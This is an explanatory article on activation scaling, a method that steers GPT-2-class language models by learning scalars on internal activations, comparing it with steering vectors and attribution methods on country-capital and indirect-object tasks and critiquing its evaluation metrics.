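# Activation scaling (ActivScalar): steering language models by rescaling component activations

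## How activation scaling works

Activation scaling changes a language model's predictions by multiplying some of the vectors inside the model by learned numbers, without changing the model's weights. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. They ask whether a model that continues the prompt "Rome is in" with "France" can be made to answer "Italy" just by lengthening, shortening or reversing a few of its internal vectors.

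Intervening on the model has a diagnostic purpose as well as a practical one. If a component matters for an answer, changing that component should change the answer. Stoehr and colleagues therefore treat a successful intervention as necessary but not sufficient for explaining which components produced the output, since an edit elsewhere might have flipped the answer equally well.

### The parts of a transformer

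A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. "Italy" is therefore more probable than "France" exactly when the logit difference, Italy's logit minus France's, is above zero.

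The transformer, the standard design for such models, computes the logits in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, 1,600 of them in GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this list, the residual stream, as simply a sum: the vector that encodes the token on entry, plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer has two blocks that contribute to it. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the stream at "in" can pick up something from "Rome". The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. One layer of GPT-2 runs like this, with LN for layer normalisation:

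attnOut = Attention(LN(stream))
new stream = stream + attnOut
mlpOut = MLP(LN(new stream))
residPost = new stream + mlpOut

Stoehr and colleagues intervene at three sites, called attnOut, mlpOut and residPost. The list of numbers at one site, layer and token position is an activation vector. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the residual stream at the final token position into logits. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are nearly a sum too. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes them as one term per component, each multiplied by the same normalisation factor.

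That factor complicates the arithmetic. Layer normalisation takes a vector x, subtracts the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies learned weights γ and offsets b:

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + b

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that neighbouring layers can absorb everything in this formula except the division by σ. Because σ depends on the whole stream, a component that writes a large vector to it changes the scale of every other component's output as received by later blocks. GPT-2 normalises before each attention block, before each MLP and again before the unembedding.

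### Adding a vector and multiplying by a number

Most people who intervene on activations add a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to an activation vector while the model runs. The practice is based on the observation, summarised in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that many concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, correspond to directions in the space of activations. Pushing an activation along such a direction strengthens the concept in the output and takes little computation.

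Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, computed their vectors from pairs of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model processed a new prompt. The prompt "I hate you because" normally led to an insult, but with the vector added, the continuation began "you are so beautiful". This method needs no training, but other researchers learn the vector by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step until the output changes as intended. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers on manipulating internal representations and found that addition was the most popular operation, ahead of projections, rotations and matrix transformations.

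Stoehr and colleagues built a learned version of addition, SteerVec, as the baseline for their own method, ActivScalar. If h is the model's activation vector at some intervention point, the rest of the model receives one of these in its place:

SteerVec: h + βv
ActivScalar: h(1 + βα)

Here v is a learned vector with as many entries as h, and α is a single learned number. The experimenter sets the strength β by hand and uses the same value at all intervention points. Setting β = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and changing the sign of β reverses the direction of the change to h. With β = 1, a scalar of 1 doubles the activation vector, −0.5 halves it, −1 sets it to zero, and −2 reverses its direction without changing its length. A steering vector can change both the length and the direction of h, while a scalar can only move h along the line it already lies on.

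At one intervention point and for one prompt, scaling is a special case of addition, with v = αh. Across prompts they differ, because a learned v stays the same while αh is always a multiple of the activation the model has just computed. Scaling a block's output therefore has no relevant effect if that output contains nothing relevant.

For GPT2-XL, with 48 layers, a 19-token prompt and one site per layer, Stoehr and colleagues calculate that ActivScalar has 48 × 19 = 912 parameters. SteerVec has 1,600 times as many, or 1,459,200. In both methods, each parameter belongs to a fixed token position, so the intervention works only on prompts of one length. A later variant, DynScalar, removes this restriction.

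*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of such interventions, lists weaknesses of both operations. Adding a vector depends on the concept having a clean linear direction, while scaling requires knowing which component to scale and usually takes trial and error to find the right amount. ActivScalar addresses both problems with scaling by placing a scalar at every chosen layer, position and site. Training then determines which scalars move away from zero.

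### The training objective

Each training example is a prompt with a correct next token and a wrong one. Stoehr and colleagues try to learn parameters that flip the answer, disturb little else, and intervene in few places. They write one term for each aim, each at most zero, and maximise the weighted sum.

Effectiveness concerns the logit difference. Let d⁺ be the difference, correct minus wrong, when β = 1, and d⁻ the difference when β = −1. The loss for one prompt is

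max(0, m − d⁺) + max(0, m + d⁻)

and the effectiveness term is minus its average over prompts. The margin m says by how much the winning token should win. With m = 1, a d⁺ of 0.4 costs 0.6, and a d⁺ of 3 costs nothing, so there is no reward for winning by more than the margin. The loss is two-sided: the same parameters that bring out "Italy" at β = 1 must bring out "France" at β = −1. This gives the learned numbers a definite scale and direction, which many other ways of scoring a model's components lack.

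Faithfulness uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. Stoehr and colleagues add the divergences from the original model at β = 1 and β = −1, average over prompts and negate the result. The stated aim is to leave all tokens except the two answers unchanged, but the formula covers the whole vocabulary, including the answers. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3. If an intervention swaps these two probabilities and changes no others, the flip is as clean as possible, but the divergence is still 0.21, so effectiveness and faithfulness conflict by construction.

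The natural measure of minimality is the number of nonzero parameters, known as the ℓ0 "norm". Gradient methods cannot minimize this count directly because it stays flat as a parameter shrinks and changes only when the parameter reaches zero, which leaves no slope to follow. The usual substitute, familiar from the LASSO method in statistics, is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the parameters' absolute values. Its slope stays the same however small a parameter gets, so it can push a parameter that contributes little all the way to zero, whereas the push from a squared penalty fades as the parameter shrinks.

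The full objective is

Ψ = effectiveness + λ_F · faithfulness + λ_M · minimality

where the weights λ_F and λ_M set the trade-off. Stoehr and colleagues tried 0, 1, 10 and 100 for both weights and for the margin. They train with Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser, for 25 epochs (passes through the data), and start all parameters from tiny random values around zero, so that training begins with a model that behaves almost normally. The settings leave their mark on the result. More epochs, a larger margin, a noisier start or a weaker ℓ1 penalty all produce scalars further from zero, by the paper's own account, so the size of a scalar means little without the settings behind it.

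### An example with two components

A simplified example shows how the objective behaves. Only two components affect the answer, their contributions add up, and normalisation has no effect. Component A adds +2 to the logit difference and component B adds −3, so the total is −1 and the wrong token has the higher logit. The example uses m = 1 and ignores faithfulness for now.

| Scalars | β | A adds | B adds | Logit difference | ℓ1 cost |
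|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | +2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| α_A = 1 | 1 | +4 | −3 | +1 | 1 |
| α_A = 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| α_B = −2/3 | 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2/3 |
| α_B = −2/3 | −1 | +2 | −5 | −3 | 2/3 |

Doubling A and cutting B to a third have the same effect on the answer, and both meet the margin in both directions. Each changes one parameter, so counting non-zero parameters would not distinguish them. The ℓ1 penalty does, because it is 2/3 for cutting B and 1 for doubling A. B needs a smaller change because each unit of α_B shifts the logit difference by 3, compared with 2 for α_A. For any positive λ_M below 3, the best solution changes only α_B. Above 3, the penalty outweighs any gain from changing the scalars, so the best solution leaves both at zero and the answer does not flip.

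Component A gets a scalar of zero, although it supplies all of the support for the correct token. A scalar near zero can therefore mean either that a component is irrelevant or that a smaller change to another component had the same effect. Faithfulness could also change the outcome, because if B contributed to many unrelated tokens as well, damping it would disturb them, and boosting A might be better overall.

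### What scaling cannot do

In the same linear setting, component j contributes d_j to the logit difference, so with scalars in place the difference is the sum of d_j(1 + βα_j) over all components. If no component favours "Italy" over "France" or the reverse, every d_j is zero, and the logit difference stays zero whatever the scalars are.

Adding a steering vector does not have this limit. The unembedding matrix has one row of weights for "Italy" and one for "France", and subtracting the second row from the first gives a direction. Moving the final stream in this direction raises the logit difference, so a steering vector along it creates a preference where there was none. Scaling can still create a preference when nonzero contributions cancel. If one component contributes +2 and another −2, rescaling either one breaks the tie.

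Real transformers are not linear, which loosens the limit further. A component that contributes nothing directly to the two logits may still feed an MLP or attention block that does, and scaling the component changes what that later block computes. Even the direct contributions are only approximately additive. Baroni and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of GPT2-Small, the separate units that make up an attention block. For 1,000 text sequences, they estimated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the normalisation factor frozen, then compared the estimate with the actual effect of removing the head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. In a version of the model retrained to run without layer normalisation, the error was zero. The toy example therefore gives a fair picture of the objective's logic,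 but it is a poor guide to the size of any scalar in GPT-2.

### Scaling the residual stream itself

A scalar on attnOut or mlpOut multiplies the output of one block, while a scalar on residPost multiplies the whole running sum at that position. Normalisation makes the effect of scaling the sum rather different. This follows from the architecture, though Stoehr and colleagues do not claim it.

Doubling every entry of a vector also doubles its mean and standard deviation, so normalisation gives the same vector as before, apart from the effect of a tiny constant inside σ. Suppose a scalar doubles the stream r at one position after layer 20. The attention block of layer 21 receives the same normalised input as before and produces the same output, a. The sum is now 2r + a, which normalises to the same vector as r + a/2. Doubling the stream therefore halves the relative weight of a and of whatever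 later blocks add at that position. A positive scalar on residPost at layer 20 gives more weight to what the model has computed by then and less to what later layers add, while a negative scalar that shrinks the stream without reversing it does the opposite. After GPT-2's last layer, no blocks remain to add anything, and the final normalisation cancels any positive factor.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains that even in unmodified models, the stream tends to grow as layers add to it, which makes it harder for later layers to change its direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model from Meta, the size of each layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the network and recovers somewhat in the last few layers. A positive residPost scalar further reduces the relative size of later layers' outputs.

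Scalars on residPost also compound. The sum that leaves layer 20 is part of the sum that leaves layer 21, so the scalar at layer 21 multiplies it again. If each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers had a residPost scalar of only 0.05, the original token vector would be about ten times as large by the end, while the output of layer 47 would grow by about a tenth. A scalar on a block's output multiplies that output only once. A large residPost scalar therefore marks a depth where the balance between early and late computation matters, but it does not single out that layer's blocks.

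### Masks, pruning and adapters

Stoehr and colleagues describe their scalars as a soft mask. A hard mask multiplies each component by 1 or 0, keeping it or switching it off, and researchers use such masks to search for the smallest part of a network that can still do a task. ActivScalar allows any factor, including negative ones, so an experimenter can gradually increase the strength of the intervention. Pruning also involves learning which parts of a network are dispensable, usually to reduce the computation needed to run it. Activation scaling saves no computation, and its purpose is to produce the map of scalars.

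The methods closest in form to ActivScalar are adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train in place of a model's full weights. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced (IA)³, an adapter that works only by multiplication. It rescales the keys and values inside attention and the hidden activations inside the MLP. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, (IA)³ trains about 0.02% of the parameters of the language model T0-3B and outperforms the better-known adapter LoRA, which trains 16 times as many. This is some evidence that rescaling can be effective, though (IA)³ can also change a vector's direction because it learns a separate factor for every coordinate, while ActivScalar has one factor for the whole vector. ActivScalar learns a new factor for each token position, whereas (IA)³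 applies the same factors at every position.

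## Scalars and steering vectors compared on two small tasks

To test whether rescaling can match addition, Stoehr and colleagues trained ActivScalar and SteerVec with the same objective and prompts. Both methods intervened on attnOut and mlpOut at every layer and token position of GPT2-Small, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activation vectors.

### The two tasks

Each prompt in the Country-Capital Conflicts task (CCC) contains a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris", followed by the question "Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The correct token is Berlin, which the model learned in training, and the wrong token is Paris, which appears in the prompt. An effective intervention makes the model answer Berlin at β = 1 and Paris at β = −1.

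The task comes from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, in which Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measured how far a statement in the prompt can shift a model's answers away from what it learned. They wrote queries about 122 kinds of fact and tested Pythia models on them. In the one model they examined closely, answers about familiar entities shifted less than answers about obscure ones. If GPT2-Small treats countries the same way, one set of scalars or vectors has to flip some answers that are hard to shift and others that are easy to shift.

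Indirect Object Identification (IOI) tests simple syntax. The prompt "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" should continue with "Anne", not "Tom". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 examples. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. The hard part for an intervention is therefore to make the model prefer the wrong name at β = −1.

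Stoehr and colleagues adapted the IOI prompts slightly. Within each task they chose prompts of equal length, with answers that are single tokens.

### How they scored the interventions

Effectiveness uses the training formula with the margin m set to 0, so it penalizes a prompt only when the intended token's logit is below the competing token's, and by the size of that gap. A score of 0 means that every answer flips as intended. The score averages the gaps, so it does not give the share of prompts that flip. A score of −0.1 could mean that one prompt in ten falls short by 1 logit and the rest flip, or that every prompt falls short by 0.1.

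A baseline intervention that does nothing has the same logit difference d at β = 1 and β = −1, so it fails in one of the two directions by the full size of d. Unmodified GPT-2 small would therefore score about −3.6 on the original IOI prompts.

Stoehr and colleagues measure faithfulness with the same formula as in training, the negated KL divergence from the original model, and its best value is also 0. For minimality, they count the parameters with an absolute value of at least 0.01, treating smaller ones as negligible.

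The terms "faithfulness" and "minimality" come from research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, but they have different meanings here. For Wang and colleagues, a circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts. A high faithfulness score for ActivScalar means only that the model's predictions have changed little.

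### The Pareto fronts

The grid has four values each for λ_F, λ_M and m, giving 64 settings per method and task. Stoehr and colleagues expected no setting to be best on all three measures, so they looked at Pareto fronts on the test prompts for effectiveness against faithfulness and for effectiveness against minimality.

Each method contributed about half of the points on the effectiveness-faithfulness fronts, and ActivScalar contributed about 85% of those on the effectiveness-minimality fronts. These results are the basis for the paper's main claim that scaling is about as effective and faithful as adding vectors and much more minimal. SteerVec was generally more effective on the training prompts, but its effectiveness dropped a lot on the test prompts. Stoehr and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, because SteerVec has so many parameters.

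An even split of the points is limited evidence because the two methods' points may lie on different parts of the front. An intervention that does nothing is useless, but it belongs on the front because it has perfect faithfulness. One method could therefore supply only half the points but most of the interventions that flip answers.

### Scalars computed from the activation

ActivScalar and SteerVec both learn parameters for fixed token positions. DynScalar, the third method in the paper, computes each scalar from the activation vector h that it is about to rescale:

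α = g · h/‖h‖

Here g is a learned vector and ‖h‖ is the length of h, so h/‖h‖ is h rescaled to length 1. The dot product is positive when h points roughly the same way as g, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. DynScalar then multiplies h by 1 + βα, as ActivScalar does. Stoehr and colleagues describe g as a probe, a learned detector that picks out the activations relevant to the task.

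Each layer and site has its own g, which all token positions share. In GPT2-Small with two sites, this gives 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 parameters, regardless of prompt length. On an 18-token CCC prompt, ActivScalar has 432 parameters and SteerVec has 331,776.

Stoehr and colleagues illustrated DynScalar on two sentences, the short Anne and Tom sentence and a longer one in which "the tired Mary" meets "her friend John". The scalars picked out the correct name in both, even though its position differed. The researchers also measured effectiveness on prompts of varying length from both tasks. After training on CCC, DynScalar scored −0.13 on CCC and −2.2 on IOI. After training on IOI, it scored −1.2 on IOI and −1.6 on CCC. Training on both tasks gave −0.29 on CCC and −1.3 on IOI, so one set of probes can serve both tasks, though it is slightly less effective on each than probes trained on that task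 alone.

The IOI results are rather poor in absolute terms. Even after training on IOI alone, the intervention falls short by 1.2 logits on average, about a third of what the model would score without intervention on the original version of the task.

### New prompts and a new template

Stoehr and colleagues also trained all three methods on CCC with the same hyperparameters and measured their effectiveness on the training prompts, test prompts and differently worded prompts. All prompts had the same length so that the two methods tied to token positions could run.

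| Effectiveness on CCC (0 is perfect) | Training prompts | Test prompts | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynScalar | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |
| SteerVec | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| ActivScalar | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |

On the first two sets of prompts, ActivScalar is clearly worse than SteerVec. A miss of 1.57 logits in one direction means that the token that should be less probable is still almost five times as probable as the other, while at 0.12 logits the two are almost equally probable.

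This doesn't necessarily contradict the Pareto fronts, which pool 64 settings and account for faithfulness, while the table gives only effectiveness at a single setting. SteerVec may owe some of its lead to disturbing other predictions more, but the table has no faithfulness scores to check this. "Comparable" fairly describes the trade-offs the two methods can reach after tuning, but it doesn't mean that ActivScalar flips answers as reliably as SteerVec at any given setting.

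The remark about overfitting fits the table less well. From training to test prompts, SteerVec's score drops by 0.06, DynScalar's by 0.19 and ActivScalar's by 0.58, so SteerVec, which has the most parameters, generalises best to new prompts with the same wording. SteerVec loses the most when the template changes, but it still scores higher than ActivScalar. Overfitting may well be a problem at other points in the grid, for instance where a large margin is combined with weak penalties.

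ActivScalar underfits this task, scoring −0.99 even on the training prompts, possibly because 432 fixed scalars are too few. DynScalar also only rescales activations but reaches −0.11, so rescaling itself is not the obstacle.

Another possible cause is the shared setting. The Adam optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so one step changes an ActivScalar scalar by about that amount. It can change a DynScalar scalar by up to √768 (about 28) times as much, because all 768 entries of g move together. When training on single prompts, Stoehr and colleagues typically gave ActivScalar a learning rate ten times that of SteerVec. If the shared setting included the learning rate, ActivScalar may not have finished training. Repeating the comparison with each method tuned separately would show whether this is the cause.

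All three methods do badly on the new template. Stoehr and colleagues were surprised that SteerVec did not do worse, given that its vectors are bound to fixed positions, and they suspect that much of its effect comes from the last token position. Binding to positions cannot fully explain the drop, because DynScalar has no such binding and still falls from −0.30 to −2.10. Its probes seem to have learned something specific to one wording.

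Some of the drop may come from the change of template rather than from the interventions. Du and colleagues found that their measures of a prompt's influence varied a good deal between a question such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and the unfinished sentence "The capital of Slovenia is", which allows more continuations. A new template can likewise change the logit difference that an intervention has to overcome. The table has no row for the unmodified model, so it is unclear whether a score of −2.66 is better than no intervention.

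### What the minimality score counts

The 85% figure depends heavily on the decision to count parameters. An 18-token CCC prompt has 12 × 2 × 18 = 432 intervention points, and ActivScalar has one parameter at each, so its count cannot exceed 432. A steering vector at a single point can count as 768 parameters, which by this measure makes it less minimal than rescaling every attention and MLP output.

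Much of ActivScalar's advantage on these Pareto fronts comes from starting with fewer parameters. A SteerVec result with more than 432 non-negligible parameters has a higher count than every ActivScalar result on the task, so it can be on the front only if it is more effective than all of them. To get down to 432, SteerVec would have to keep 99.87% of its parameters below the threshold.

The threshold is also hard to compare across methods. A scalar of 0.01 changes an activation by 1% of its length, whereas an entry of 0.01 in a steering vector is an absolute amount. If all 768 entries of a steering vector were 0.009, the vector would have a length of about 0.25, yet none of its entries would count. This favours SteerVec, though it is unlikely to make up for each vector having 768 entries to a single scalar.

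Counting the points where the intervention changes the activation by more than some fixed percentage of its length would be fairer, because the same rule would apply to both methods. It would also be closer to the original idea of minimality. Wang and colleagues count places in the model when they describe their IOI circuit as 26 attention heads, or 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

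The training penalty would also have to change. An ℓ1 penalty on SteerVec sums the absolute values of the vector entries, which pushes individual entries toward zero but doesn't specifically favor zeroing the whole vector at a point. A group penalty sums the lengths of the vectors, one per point, and can push an entire vector to zero. ActivScalar has only one scalar per point, so the two penalties are identical there.

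Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, combined both kinds of penalty in a method called LinEAS, which multiplies every entry of an activation vector by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. On the language model Qwen-7B, with only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences as training data, LinEAS kept its reduction in toxic output when it changed only about 1% of the entries. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly as the changes became sparser. When they used LinEAS to make Gemma2-2B bring up five different concepts, a strong group penalty concentrated the changes in a few layers, which were consistently the same across concepts.

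An intervention with an additive part can thus be very sparse under a suitable penalty. Stoehr and colleagues trained SteerVec with only the ℓ1 penalty, so their results don't show how few points it needs on CCC or IOI. They also call ActivScalar minimal for a reason that doesn't depend on the number of points: a scalar, unlike a steering vector, cannot turn an activation in a new direction.

### What the faithfulness score penalises

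Because the KL divergence also covers the two answer tokens, even a flip that leaves all other tokens' probabilities unchanged lowers the faithfulness score. The IOI averages indicate roughly how much. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%. With a logit difference of 3.56, the wrong name would have about 1.4%.

Suppose a prompt has these values. To flip the answer at β = −1, an intervention must at least make the two names equally likely. One intervention could give each name a probability of 25.2% and leave every other token unchanged, which produces a divergence of 0.56. Another could give each name 12.5% and raise the probability of every other token by half, which produces a divergence of 0.41. The second gets the better faithfulness score even though it changes the probability of every other token. The score can therefore rank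 interventions in the wrong order when it is used to measure whether other tokens stay unaffected.

Flipping answers lowers the faithfulness scores of both ActivScalar and SteerVec, so this penalty distorts the comparison between them less than the parameter count does. But the method that flips more answers loses more faithfulness, so part of the trade-off on the effectiveness-faithfulness front exists because the faithfulness score penalizes effectiveness.

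More recent work on steering avoids this problem when measuring side effects. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compute the KL divergence on neutral, unrelated sentences. They adjust the strength of each steering direction until this divergence reaches a fixed small value, then compare how well the directions steer. They caution that equal divergence on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on the task. The same test could be used on ActivScalar if the neutral sentences had as many tokens as the training prompts.

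In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered GPT-2 small and three other models along features, which are directions that a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder) finds in the activations. The side-effect score is the number of other features that move noticeably in a later layer, divided by the size of the intended effect, measured as the overall change in the logits. The score is a ratio, so a strong intervention does not score worse just because it is strong.

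### Limitations that the authors state

Stoehr and colleagues name model size as a limitation. The largest models in the paper are GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia-1.4B. They expect no problems with larger models beyond the extra computing power needed, but they did not test this. They also note that the tasks are small and synthetic, and they suggest trying more realistic data with longer prompts. For DynScalar, they think a more flexible function than a single dot product might improve the results.

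They also concede that the many hyperparameters make the method harder to use. The learning rate, batch size and number of training examples strongly affect the results, in addition to λ_F, λ_M and m. But they argue that a setting with a clear meaning is a useful control, since raising λ_M gives sparser scalars that are easier to read. Other methods also involve delicate choices. Activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model, requires choosing how to corrupt the prompt for one of the runs.

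The synthetic prompts may matter more than this list of limitations suggests. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts built from templates and counted an answer as right only if the model produced the correct name. It succeeded on 79.7% of them. When the object in the sentence was "the keys", it failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the 255 prompts that mentioned one of seven other objects, such as a drink or a book. Over five random versions of the prompt set, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. An average IOI score can therefore depend a great deal on which objects the prompts contain, although researchers usually treat the objects as interchangeable.

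## What the learned scalars show about the model

In most earlier work that rescaled parts of a language model, researchers first scored the components, then scaled the highest-scoring ones to confirm that they mattered. Stoehr and colleagues reverse this order by first training a working intervention, then using its scalars to explain the model.

Applying the resulting map of scalars does flip the answer, but other maps might flip it too. How much this map explains about the model depends on how many others would also flip the answer.

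### The map for one sentence

The main example uses GPT2-XL and an IOI prompt in which "Tom" is the correct answer and "Anne" the wrong one. Stoehr and colleagues placed the scalars on residPost. After training, the scalars strengthened the activations at "Tom", mostly around layers 15 to 20 of 48, and weakened those at "Anne". The logit difference changed sign between β = −1 and β = 1, so the intervention worked.

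The scalars single out the two names, which is reassuring, but anyone could have guessed those positions from the sentence alone. The depth of the scalars would be new information about the model, but it is harder to interpret because a residPost scalar shifts the balance between early and late layers and doesn't single out one layer's blocks.

### Refitting the steering vectors

Stoehr and colleagues also trained steering vectors five times on the same prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the ranking of intervention points by change in vector length was more stable. The length changed most at token positions similar to those of the large scalars.

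The lengths of the steering vectors don't establish that magnitude carries the signal and direction is arbitrary, so they don't justify a method that learns only magnitudes. They measure the added vectors, not the model's own activations. A long steering vector shows where adding something helps, but rescaling the activation already there may not help.

Vectors that point in different directions can also change the answer in the same way. Suppose only one direction at a given point in the model affects the answer, and each fitted vector lies at 60 degrees to it, with the rest of its length spread randomly over the other 1,599 dimensions. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, although both affect the answer entirely through the component they share.

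Some of the disagreement may come from the random starting values. According to the paper, these are Gaussian noise, N(0, 10⁻⁵), and a typical learning rate for steering vectors on a single prompt is 0.0001. At that rate, Adam would move each entry by roughly 0.0025 over 25 epochs of one step each. If 10⁻⁵ is the variance, as the notation usually means, the starting values have a typical size of 0.003, which is more than training adds. Two runs that learned the same thing would then have a cosine similarity below 0.4. If 10⁻⁵ is the standard deviation, the noise is negligible and the runs did find different solutions. Subtracting the starting values before comparing directions would show whether the runs learned different things.

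The SteerVec refits suggest that the places where steering helps are fairly reproducible on this prompt, but the paper reports no such test for the scalars.

### The last token position as a gate

Stoehr and colleagues suggest that SteerVec worked as well as it did on a new prompt template because the last token position acts as a gate, where the model promotes or suppresses information gathered from the rest of the prompt. The architecture makes some version of this true, because information from earlier positions must reach the last one through an attention block before it can affect the answer. Their stronger claim is that much of the choice between the two answers happens at that last position.

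Two earlier studies of individual attention heads support it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used the prompts about false capitals on which CCC is based. For each head in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much its output at the last position favoured the memorised capital over the one in the prompt. They identified the eighth head in layer 16 as a "memory head" and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, which corresponds to an activation scalar of −1.7. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that repeated the false capital rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that gave the memorised capital fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

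In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT2-Small repeated the false answer in 96% of 10,000 cases. Two attention heads in the last two layers countered this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, rather than by raising the logit of "Apple", which makes them close to a literal gate. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention from the last position to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

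Stoehr and colleagues trained scalars for individual heads at the last position and compared them with loose replications of both analyses. On Pythia-1.4B, the heads with large scalars overlapped considerably with the high-scoring heads, but some large scalars also appeared in lower layers. On GPT2-Small, both approaches picked out the eighth head in layer 11, one of Ortu and colleagues' two suppressing heads. The evidence consists of heatmaps, based on a single iPhone prompt for GPT2-Small, and the paper gives no numerical measure of overlap.

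The learned scalars and the head scores should overlap somewhat. If contributions simply add up, raising a component's scalar changes the logit difference at a rate equal to that component's contribution, which is also what the head scores measure. The two methods should diverge where a head works indirectly, by changing what later blocks compute, and this could explain the extra heads in lower layers. Yu and colleagues found a second head, in layer 12, with a similar effect when scaled, but found it harder to interpret.

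Neither comparison tests the gate hypothesis, because the scalars acted only at the last position. A direct test would train one set of scalars at that position and another set at all other positions, then compare their effectiveness.

Even heads whose role is well supported may matter only for a narrow range of prompts. The memory head mostly promotes geographical words, and scaling it did not increase either kind of answer on a broader set of facts. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues. But in GPT2-Small, boosting the heads made the true answer win only for prompts about vehicles, computers and telecoms, many of which contain the answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator". In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the best comparable changes raised the share of true answers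 only from 15% to 22%.

### Attribution scores used as scalars

Several standard methods give each component an attribution score for its effect on the logit difference. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a corrupted prompt and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same change from gradients, so it doesn't need a separate run for each component. Direct logit attribution measures how far a component's output points towards one answer token's unembedding vector and away from the other's.

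Stoehr and colleagues used these scores as scalars without further training, substituting them for α in h(1 + βα). On a CCC prompt in GPT2-Small, all three methods and ActivScalar highlighted similar places, including the false capital "London". The scores from activation patching and attribution patching flipped the answer on that prompt and on one about another country. This surprised Stoehr and colleagues because neither method is designed to produce scores of a suitable size for steering. The scores from direct logit attribution were much larger and failed on both prompts.

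That failure may have more to do with the size of the changes than with their location. In the earlier example, component A contributes +2 to the logit difference and component B contributes −3. If we use these contributions as the scalars and set β = 0.1, A grows to 2.4 and B shrinks to −2.1, so the difference rises from −1 to +0.3 and the answer flips. In general, if contributions add up, using them as scalars changes the difference by β times the sum of their squares, which is always in the intended direction. But at β = 1, the same scalars triple A and replace B with its reverse at twice the length. Changes that large could easily disrupt a real transformer. Stoehr and colleagues suggest fitting β separately for fixed attribution scores as future work, and this would be the fair way to test direct logit attribution too.

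### Does a successful edit reveal a location?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps with changing it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the original activations in a few layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to replace the fact with a false one.

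Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit, in which case edits should work best at layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. They also tried erasing facts, reinforcing them and other variants, but tracing never explained more than about 3% of additional variation. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information, which is a separate question from where to intervene to change its output.

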